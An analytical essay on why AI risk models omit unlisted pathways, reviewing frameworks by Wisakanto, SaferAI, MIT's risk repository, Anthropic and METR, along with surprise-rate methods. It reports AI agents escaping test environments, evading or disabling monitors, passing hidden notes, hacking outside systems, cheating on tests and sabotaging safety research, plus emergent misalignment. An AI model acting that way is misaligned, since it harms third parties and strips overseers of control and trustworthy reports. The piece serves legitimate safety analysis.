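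Like the nuclear war model with 14 scenarios, the taxonomy is nearly complete at the top level and has gaps lower down. Some cases are hard to classify even at the top level. For example, a war between two countries over AI chip factories could start without any AI system doing anything, so it is hard to say which aspect it starts from. At the lowest level, Wisakanto and her co-authors call their hazards "illustrative rather than comprehensive" and tell assessors to add their own.

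Combinations are a bigger problem. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network. Together these could allow sophisticated attacks that no two of them would make possible, so even an assessor who checked every pair would miss the danger. For combinations of three or more, the framework relies on catalogues of threats that people have already thought of. It also has no general rule for when to stop searching, so assessors decide for each aspect when they have looked at enough hazards, and write down why.

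The final calculation has no "other" branch. Assessors assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, and a table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary gives the highest level among the scenarios, without combining their probabilities. Suppose an assessor lists 20 independent scenarios, each with a 2% chance of causing the same severe harm. The chance that at least one occurs is 33%, but the summary shows the risk level for a single scenario with a 2% chance.

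An omitted scenario changes the maximum only if it has a higher risk level than every scenario on the list. The maximum is therefore less sensitive to many small omissions than a total would be, but it doesn't estimate total risk. Wisakanto and her co-authors recommend an "ample buffer" for unknown risks. They don't say how large it should be, and they concede that their method can't fully address such risks.

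### Scenarios chosen from 560 combinations

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make the opposite choice and study a few scenarios in detail. They work mainly at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and have tested the method most thoroughly on cyberattacks. For each scenario they estimate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

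They first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts made these judgments for one scenario, and language models simulating experts produced estimates for other scenarios.

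To choose scenarios, the team combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities. They dropped most of these, keeping those that were historically common, plausible and likely to be affected by AI, along with a few novel elements. The team built the combinations from existing lists, so an attacker or method missing from those lists would not appear in any combination.

The team considered adding a leak term for causes not in the model. In a footnote, they acknowledge its importance, say that they don't claim to have included every path to success, and set the leak to zero "for the sake of simplicity". In an invented example, suppose an attacker can enter a network by tricking an employee (20%) or by exploiting a software flaw (10%). The OR gate gives a 28% chance of getting in. With a 5% leak for every other way in, the chance rises to 31.6%. If an attack had five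 such steps, the chance of completing all five would be 0.17% without the leaks and 0.32% with them, so leaving out a modest leak at each step can nearly halve the estimate.

Such leaks would cover only unlisted ways of completing a listed step. An attack that follows different steps, or that matches a combination the team dropped, would need a separate "other" branch alongside the scenarios.

Some of the missing probability may already be in the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who is asked whether a government's hackers would get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has named. Splitting the question into specific methods leaves some of these out, so the team stops splitting a step when splitting it further would add more error than it removes. This is sensible, but it relies on experts to allow for what isn't listed, which the mechanics in the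 car experiment did only in part.

Murray and his co-authors also tested whether their reviewers were paying attention. They gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that reviewers catch wrong numbers, although it comes from one person. It provides little evidence about whether they would notice a missing pathway, which the team could test by deleting a step or a scenario.

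They admit that their selection favours historically common scenarios and may miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. They think this may be acceptable over 12 months, because novel scenarios are probably "a fairly small part of the risk universe". This is in effect an "other" branch, but they don't give it a number. If "fairly small" meant 10% of the total risk, they could divide their result by 0.9 to include it. By the end of the following year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. At least one kind of novel attacker had therefore arrived within the 12 months, though this doesn't prove that novel attacks cause much of the damage.

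Leaving out unlisted pathways matters most when someone compares the modelled risk with a limit. Murray and colleagues propose working out how a modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents, then adjusting the limit to match. Suppose a government would accept $1 billion a year in damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the modelled scenarios account for 40% of the risk. Their combined damage would then have to stay below $400 million a year. The 40% is a completeness factor, and Murray and colleagues give no procedure for estimating it.

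### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but these often depend on vague terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn such thresholds into probabilities. Its example concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. The network links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The example illustrates the method and is not a finished estimate of risk.

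To build a network, analysts break a threshold down until they have enough variables to describe every part of it. The instructions include no leak term, but they do include a check for "content validity", in which reviewers ask whether key variables are missing. This check is a small pathway search that can find only what the reviewers think of.

The paper presents updating as one of the main advantages of a Bayesian network, since new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. But evidence can't change the probability of a variable that isn't in the network. Someone has to notice the omission and redraw the network, which is why the paper calls for regular reviews of the structure as well as the numbers. The paper also suggests testing whether an existing network correctly predicts new incidents. If analysts dated each version of the network, they could also count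 the incidents that had no place in it, which would give them a surprise rate.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises companies for concentrating on novel, unlikely threats and neglecting common techniques that AI might improve. This criticism is fair for fraud, where common techniques cause most of the harm, but the same advice would fill a catastrophe model with familiar pathways, as Murray and colleagues' selection rules do.

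### Lower bounds on risk

The three methods' lead authors later co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts. They warn that if the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of the possibilities, the results may systematically underestimate the total risk, and they conclude that many current methods may provide only lower bounds. They also report that no objective criteria exist for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established lists of attack techniques. Coverage is harder still to judge for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because there are no historical cases for comparison.

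The result is certain to be a lower bound only if the numbers for the listed pathways are not too high, as with Hellman's model of a crisis over Cuba. In these models, most of those numbers come from judgment.

The workshop paper argues that lower bounds are still useful for some decisions. A regulator needs an upper bound to set a safety limit. But to decide which safeguard to fund first, it may be enough that different models rank the safeguards in the same order, even if they disagree about the total damage.

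A model without an "other" branch can also rank safeguards incorrectly, because it is biased against those that work broadly. Suppose the listed pathways carry 10 units of risk and the unlisted ones carry 20. A better email filter removes half of the listed risk and none of the unlisted risk, a reduction of 5 units. A general limit on what AI agents may do without permission removes 30% of both, a reduction of 9 units. A model with only the listed pathways would show a reduction of 5 units for the filter and 3 for the general limit, and so would rank the filter higher.

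Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. They say that agreement between the models should increase confidence in the results. Such a comparison is a good test of the assumptions that differ between the models, but it can't reveal a pathway that every team has overlooked. The paper's research priorities include better ways of measuring coverage.

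### How much a typical list covers

Comparing each published list with all the others combined gives a rough measure of its coverage. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using a database hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The March 2026 version of the database contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. It groups the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* gives these counts for the first edition.

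| | First edition | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomains in the combined list | 23 | 24 |
| Share covered by a typical document | 34% (average) | 33% (median, 8 of 24) |
| Share covered by the broadest document | 70% | 83% (20 of 24) |

No document in either edition covers every subdomain, and the narrowest document in the latest edition covers only one. A company that based its risk assessment on a single typical document would start without two-thirds of the subdomains that others had already identified.

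The 33% is not a completeness factor, partly because many of the documents were not meant to cover everything. The subdomains also range from offensive content to weapons capable of mass harm, so a document could omit most of them and still include most of the catastrophic risk. A document can also mention a subdomain but leave out the pathways within it that matter most.

A kind of risk that is missing from all 74 documents is also missing from the repository, and the repository's figures help explain how that could happen. Coverage is very uneven. Harm to AI systems themselves appears in only 3% of the frameworks, and risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7%. If a kind of risk had an independent 1% chance of appearing in each document, it would be absent from all 74 nearly half the time. If the chance were one in three, the probability of that would be less than one in a trillion.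 The documents aren't independent, because their authors read one another's work, so the real chance of a shared omission may be higher.

The growth of the MIT AI Risk Repository is a poor guide to how many risks remain unlisted. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine new frameworks added about 200 risk categories in December 2025. That is about 22 per framework, close to the average of 23 for the whole collection. The database includes many overlapping entries, so it would keep growing at this rate even if new documents only repeated old ideas. The increase from 23 to 24 subdomains is better evidence that the list was incomplete, although it also depends on how the team draws its categories.

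### Anthropic's pathways and METR's review

AI companies now publish their own assessments of whether their models might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic began with a pilot report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, and published further risk reports in 2026. The pathways in this work include:

- deliberately poor work on safety research
- hidden flaws that the model plants in its successors
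- escape from the company's control
- unauthorised operation inside the company
- sabotage at other AI developers or in governments

In the pilot, Anthropic presented its list as the most salient pathways, which is a weaker claim than saying the list was complete. It also argued more generally that the model did not seem to have consistent, dangerous goals of its own, and that it was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage reliably without detection. Anthropic did not consider these two general arguments sufficient by themselves, so it also examined the pathways one by one.

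The general arguments are the only part of this reasoning that could cover unlisted pathways. A check on the model's code can stop it from planting a flaw, but does nothing about a pathway that doesn't involve code. A model with no harmful goals, on the other hand, would not deliberately follow any harmful pathway, whether or not someone had listed it. (It could still cause harm by mistake.)

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a later version of Anthropic's case in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out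 misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's conclusion therefore relies more on the argument from capabilities than on the one from goals. The capabilities argument weakens as models become more capable, and it is incomplete even for current models. As Wisakanto and colleagues describe it, an argument from inability works by showing that a system lacks some capability that a particular pathway requires. Nobody knows what an unlisted pathway requires, and it may require less than the listed ones. A model's failure to do something in a test also doesn't prove that it can't do it. Limited capabilities are a good reason to think that many unlisted pathways are closed, but they don't quantify the ones that remain open.

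### What the EU Code requires

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories with the most advanced models to look for risks beyond a fixed list. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a wider list of risks that their model might pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking account of what they know about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. Their testing must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

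The Code requires a company to search for pathways and estimate the risks it identifies, but not to include an "other" branch that estimates how much it may have missed. It also requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is, so a company could meet this requirement with a model that sets its leak term to zero.

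## Can the record of AI surprises set a probability for unlisted pathways?

Analysts who can't list every pathway can still count how often AI has surprised people, as engineers have counted surprises in rockets and reactors. Several well-documented candidate surprises have occurred since the start of 2025, including a training effect that researchers did not expect and a series of incidents in which AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, broke into other people's computer systems.

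### What the count would need

Calculating a surprise rate for AI requires a list fixed at a known date, a count of later events that were not on it, and a measure of exposure to divide by. Dated lists are easy to find. The AI Risk Repository has had dated editions since 2024, and Anthropic's pilot sabotage report set out pathways for one model in 2025.

Exposure is harder to measure for AI than for nuclear reactors, where one reactor-year is much like another. An AI analyst could count months, models, training runs or tasks. OpenAI has released at least one such figure. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that a monitoring system had spent five months reviewing tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. None set off the most serious kind of alert, and about 1,000 set off a moderate one, many because of deliberate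 tests. AINews adds that less than 0.1% of agent activity escaped the monitoring. If there were 30 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one serious event in 10 million runs.

Less than four months later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The bound may still have been right for coding agents, but this incident took place during evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors did not run on those evaluations. The 30 million runs therefore measured exposure to a different activity.

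The number of events also depends on the unit counted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. By 26 September, it had already warned more than 100 organisations about such activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 entries. None of these numbers is a count of surprises, because an incident may follow a pathway that people had listed years earlier. To count surprises, someone would have to compare each incident with those earlier lists.

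### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues gave finished language models extra training, called fine-tuning, on a narrow set of examples that taught them to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised Nazis, although at other times they answered normally. The team called this emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the training code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code for a security class.

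Betley's team made the discovery by accident, according to his account, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *On Emergent Misalignment*. The team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When asked how well they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

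This surprise is better documented than most. Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this a "little survey" and says he is not aware of any theory that predicted the effect.

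Earlier lists of AI risks seem to have omitted the pathway from a narrow flaw in the training data to general malice, though they included related risks. The first edition of the AI Risk Repository had a category for AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. By 2023, researchers also knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals, an effect that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats as related but distinct. The pathway would count as unlisted for a 2024 risk model that gave it no probability.

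Later work makes it less clear how to count this surprise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it considerably more brittle than earlier papers implied. For instance, response length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so an analyst could count the effect as one surprise or several.

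Anthropic has also produced the effect with realistic training, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers then used that model to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. In the interview, Evans also describes internal Anthropic models that were trained to answer even harmful requests and turned out to have some malicious tendencies that nobody had intended.

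### Agents that broke into other systems

The Hugging Face incident began with cybersecurity tests in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, then searched other companies' systems for test answers. OpenAI found four patterns behind this: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals.

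Reward hacking, or cheating for a higher score, was on everyone's list. OpenAI's own example, about ten years old, is a program that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. In July 2026, thezvi called a model's willingness to get round its restrictions to complete a task "the most classic alignment failure of all". Anthropic's 2025 list included escape from the company's control.

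OpenAI seems to have underrated the chance of a breakout during its own tests. The best evidence is that it left its monitors off and gave the isolated machines access to a shared internal service. It probably would have done neither if it had expected a breakout.

The communication between agents is harder to classify. Agents that were meant to work separately left notes for one another and began to divide up the work. OpenAI believes this grew out of other training, in which agents were supposed to cooperate. The AI Risk Repository already had a category for risks from several interacting AI systems, though few of the frameworks in it cover them. Whether that category includes spontaneous cooperation between separate test runs depends on how broadly one reads it.

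Many of the 19 published cases look more familiar. One agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In another June incident, an agent entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

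Whether the Medicare breach counts as unlisted depends on the list. Anyone worried about loss of control had already thought of agents that exceed their permissions. But SaferAI's formula for cyberattack damage starts with the number of attackers. Nobody was attacking in this case, so the formula would have given an expected damage of zero for such events.

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access but without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

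Human attackers had already used this tactic. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Whoever planted it had spent years gaining the maintainer's trust, while other accounts pressed him to accept help. Published lists also included sabotage by an AI, so this pathway was listed but probably underrated. The institute's later experiments suggest one reason: an assessor who relied on the model's answers about such attacks would have put the risk too low. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, but telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

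| Case | Nearest entries on earlier lists | Status of the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | AI with harmful goals; refusals weakened by fine-tuning | Absent |
| Cheating on tests | Reward hacking | Expected |
| Breaking out of a test into other companies' systems | Escape from the developer's control | Listed but underrated |
| Cooperation between separate test runs | Risks from interacting AI systems, on a few lists | Disputable |
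| Medicare breach | Agents that exceed their permissions | Listed but underrated; absent from the attacker-based model |
| UK test incident | Sabotage by AI; the same tactic used by people | Listed but underrated |

### Hindsight and the missing multiplier

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows what happened, so a vague entry such as "loss of control" looks like a forecast. After the emergent misalignment paper came out, several people said they had expected the result. Thezvi names one who had predicted beforehand that changing some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably. The prediction was much vaguer than the result, and he said he was still surprised.

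Explaining a surprise later doesn't change its classification either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether the spread of bad behaviour looks so surprising once you examine how the model represents the training data. A good explanation might make the next effect of this kind predictable, but the first one would still be missing from the frozen list.

Betley's team avoided the problem by asking for judgments before anyone knew the answer. The same method could work for incidents. Reviewers would receive a frozen list and a mix of real and invented incident descriptions. They would decide, without knowing which incidents were real, whether the list covered each one.

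Taken at face value, the table contains one or two surprises in the 22 months from January 2025 to October 2026, or about 0.5 to 1.1 a year. Even if the count is exactly one, the 90% interval for the annual rate is wide, from about 0.03 to 2.6. The cases are also not a fair sample, because they are in the table as a result of becoming well known.

The larger problem is that neither surprise was a catastrophe. To estimate the risk from unlisted pathways, an analyst would have to multiply the rate of new kinds of misbehaviour by the chance that a new kind leads to disaster. At one surprise a year, a chance of one in 1,000 gives a risk of 0.1% a year, and a chance of one in ten gives about 10%. One or two harmless outcomes are too little evidence to choose between those estimates.

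### Borrowing the spaceflight margins

An analyst could skip the count and borrow a ratio from another field. The largest margin in NASA's table, based on early Soviet rockets, is 9. If a full analysis put the known risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, then

total risk = 1% × (1 + 9) = 10%.

With the Shuttle's margin of 4, the total would be 5%. Critics of the leading AI companies would say AI meets all the conditions for the largest margin, though the companies would deny that they put cost or schedule well ahead of safety.

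Benjamin and colleagues found similar ratios outside spaceflight. The total initial risk was about six times the known risk in data on hydro-mechanical devices, and about three times the known risk in data on US Army equipment such as helicopters, missiles and radar. Both figures rely on an assumption that better technology had halved the risk over time. Benjamin and colleagues thought their results might apply across industries, but cautioned that most of the data came from the space programme.

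All of these ratios come from repeated, survivable losses, which an AI catastrophe would not provide. It's also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI system. The margin falls to zero after 125 flights if the risk has levelled off. If a flight is one question to a chatbot, a popular model passes 125 within seconds of its release. If a flight is a new generation of models, reaching 125 will take decades, and the design will have changed every time.

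Applying the margin requires a known risk to multiply, which AI analysts don't have because existing models either cover only a few scenarios or don't combine their scenarios into a total. The formula can also give impossible results when the known risk is large, since a known risk of 12% would give a total of 120%. Multiplying the underlying rate by ten instead avoids this and gives 72%, but the factor of ten is no better supported. The 10% in the first example shows how much a model might be missing if AI resembled a Soviet rocket of the 1950s, but it isn't evidence of that resemblance.

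### Exposure that changes during the count

Reactors changed slowly enough for analysts to add up 15,000 reactor-years, though even those covered several designs. AI changes much faster. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup was probably mostly due to AI helping with the research, according to the assessment.

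A surprise rate measured in the earlier period would therefore be out of date. The annual rate should double if new pathways appear in proportion to new abilities, or rise with the number of tasks that agents perform if they appear in proportion to use. Emergent misalignment suggests that ability matters, because Evans's team saw much less of it when they trained weaker models on the insecure code. The same experiment a few years earlier might have found nothing.

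The rate can change even within one model. OpenAI found that complex cheating and severe unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A rate measured among ordinary customers could therefore be far too low for the company's own experiments.

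Late discovery distorts the count further. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, so a count at the end of June would have missed them. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by measuring how long earlier cases took to be reported. That works only if the delay is stable, and OpenAI may have changed it by since extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. A higher count next year could reflect more incidents or better detection.

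Publication practices have changed too. OpenAI published the first reports under its new disclosure framework only in September 2026, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). A month later, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described agents that had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Such agents can reduce the number of recorded incidents without any improvement in safety.

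### Forecasting rare cases of a known behaviour

Analysts can do much better when they know what they are looking for. For example, the UK AI Security Institute measured how often models try to cheat on its tests and found rates of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6% for OpenAI's Sol, as cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*.

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in a test but will appear among billions of real requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast them. A model's answers vary, so even a request that it nearly always refuses has some small probability, p, of producing a harmful answer. The team estimates p for each test request, either by sampling many answers or by reading probabilities directly from the model. It then converts p to a score:

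score = −ln(−ln p).

A higher score means a more dangerous request. In a larger set of requests, the worst one is usually more dangerous. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggest that its score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, n:

score of the worst request ≈ c + d × ln n.

The team finds c and d by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to larger values of n. Every tenfold increase in requests therefore divides −ln p by the same factor. If the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of success and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, the factor is 1.5, and the forecast continues as follows.

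| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Probability that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in their main test, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about 50-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's own data elsewhere.

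This method improves on the rule of three because it uses how close each harmless answer came to being harmful. But someone has to define the harmful behaviour before the test begins. A developer who had fine-tuned a model on insecure code might have used the method to forecast accurately how often it would write insecure code, but could not have learned from that forecast that the model would also praise Nazis.

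A broader definition, such as "anything the user would not have authorised", would cover behaviours that nobody has listed, but the test could still detect only those its grader recognises. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct.

The test requests must also resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of requests, by up to a factor of 1,000, and did not study what happens when people start using a model in new ways. Their method therefore reduces uncertainty about listed pathways but does not change the probability of the "other" branch.

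### Whether small surprises come first

On a more hopeful view, a count may not be needed. If large surprises usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, people can add each new pathway to the list before it does serious damage. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Emergent misalignment is a better example, because researchers found it in a contrived experiment before it turned up unintentionally in models that Anthropic was using.

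How much protection this offers depends on how often the small versions happen and what share of them people notice. Suppose an unlisted pathway produces a minor incident once a month and a catastrophe once in ten years. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is 0.8%. But if people notice one minor incident in ten and need three months to close the pathway, the chance of a catastrophe before they close it is about 10%. In this example, better detection helps more than a faster response. Noticing every incident would lower the chance to about 3%, even with a three-month response, while responding within a week would lower it only to 8%.

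People also have to recognise what they see and pass it on. At OpenAI, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. An internal team observed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the security response in early July did not hear about it. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, six weeks after the team saw this smaller surprise. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

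Other organisations can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company notified the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. As AI progress speeds up, the models' capabilities change more during a three-month delay.

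The repair has to cover more than the incident that prompted it. In early July, OpenAI's security team blocked a known weakness in the shared service and rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' message board. By 8 July, the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board. OpenAI's later changes, such as blocking live internet access during training and evaluation, should close many pathways, including some that nobody has listed.

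Finally, the dangerous pathway must have small versions. It may have none if an attack needs three abilities at once, as in Wisakanto's example. A system with only two of them may do nothing that anyone would report, so the first visible event could be the full attack.

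## Can a search find the missing pathways when an AI system may choose among them?

If there may be no small incidents to learn from, people have to look for pathways in advance. HAZOP and similar methods were designed for failures that nobody chooses, such as a cracked pipe. An AI system searching for ways to reach a goal could choose a pathway because people overlooked it, much as a thief may use a door because nobody locked it, even if the system isn't trying to do harm.

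### Blocking nine pathways out of ten

Suppose a virus could escape from a laboratory by ten pathways, each with a probability of 1% a year, and the safety officer has listed and blocked nine of them. If all ten are accidents, she has reduced the annual risk from about 10% to 1%. Suppose instead that the 10% is the chance that someone steals the virus, and that thieves choose among the ten pathways at random. If every thief who finds a pathway blocked then uses the tenth, the risk is still 10%.

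Most cases lie somewhere in between. If m is the share of blocked attempts that move to the tenth pathway and succeed there, then

remaining risk = 1% + m × 9%.

| Share of blocked attempts that move (m) | Remaining risk per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accidents) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

An attempt moves to the tenth pathway only if the thief still wants the virus, knows of that pathway and can use it. If all thieves still want the virus, half know of the pathway and 40% of those can use it, m is 0.2 and the safeguards are still well worth having. The argument applies most strongly to an agent that is determined, well informed and capable. As AI systems improve, they are likely to become better informed and more capable, but whether they are determined depends on their training.

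The amount of risk a model leaves out therefore depends on what people do about the pathways it lists. If an analyst correctly puts the unlisted risk at 1%, that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten after people block the listed pathways.

### Attackers who do their own research

Brown and Cox (2011) made a related argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They objected that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, but models such as the US government's bioterrorism event tree contain only what the defender knows.

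In their main example, a terrorist can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B, so it recommends protecting heavily against B. But if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work, he chooses B 60% of the time and falls back on A the other 40%.

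| Defence | Expected deaths if he can't investigate B | Expected deaths if he can |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The better choice changes, although the defender's original probabilities were correct.

Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the terrorist can investigate both plans, because he will give up if neither would work. This is true of the number of attacks but not of the number of deaths. In their example, an attack without research succeeds 60% of the time. If he researches both plans, he attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds.

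Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker might always pick the third, assuming that the defender has prepared for the first two and that the last two are too difficult. The two attacks ranked most likely would then never happen.

Records of past attacks can mislead too, since a type of attack can look more dangerous than it is if skilled attackers favored it. In another invented example, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, but skilled attackers had made nearly all their attempts with A.

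| Attackers | Success of type A | Success of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

For either group, B is about twice as likely to succeed. If the defender strengthens protection against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double. Estimates of completeness based on past incidents have the same problem. A list that covers 90% of past attacks may cover few future attacks, because the record shows which pathways attackers preferred under the old defences.

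Brown and Cox recommend hedging against everything the attacker might know and making infrastructure quicker to recover. They accept that analysts could model an attacker's research with decision trees or game trees. But both the hedge and the trees require a list of possible plans. If the attacker has a plan the defender has never thought of, splitting the budget among the listed plans doesn't help, though quick recovery might.

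### The nearest unblocked strategy

A terrorist wants to get past the defences, but a similar argument in AI alignment doesn't require hostility. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, considers a system that ranks possible actions by how well they serve its goal. If the programmers penalise the top-ranked action, X, the system turns to the next best, which may be a close variant of X that the penalty doesn't cover.

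The entry's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers forbid that, and it turns to cocaine. They then forbid every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a new one. After further bans, it considers paying humans to administer the drugs, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take them. After each ban the AI behaves well until it becomes more capable and finds new options, so a period of good behaviour is poor evidence that the list of bans is complete.

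Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The system must be searching for actions that meet some criterion, there must be too many similar actions for anyone to check them all, and the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition because a programmer can examine all nine squares, and chess doesn't meet the third because its rules define a win exactly.

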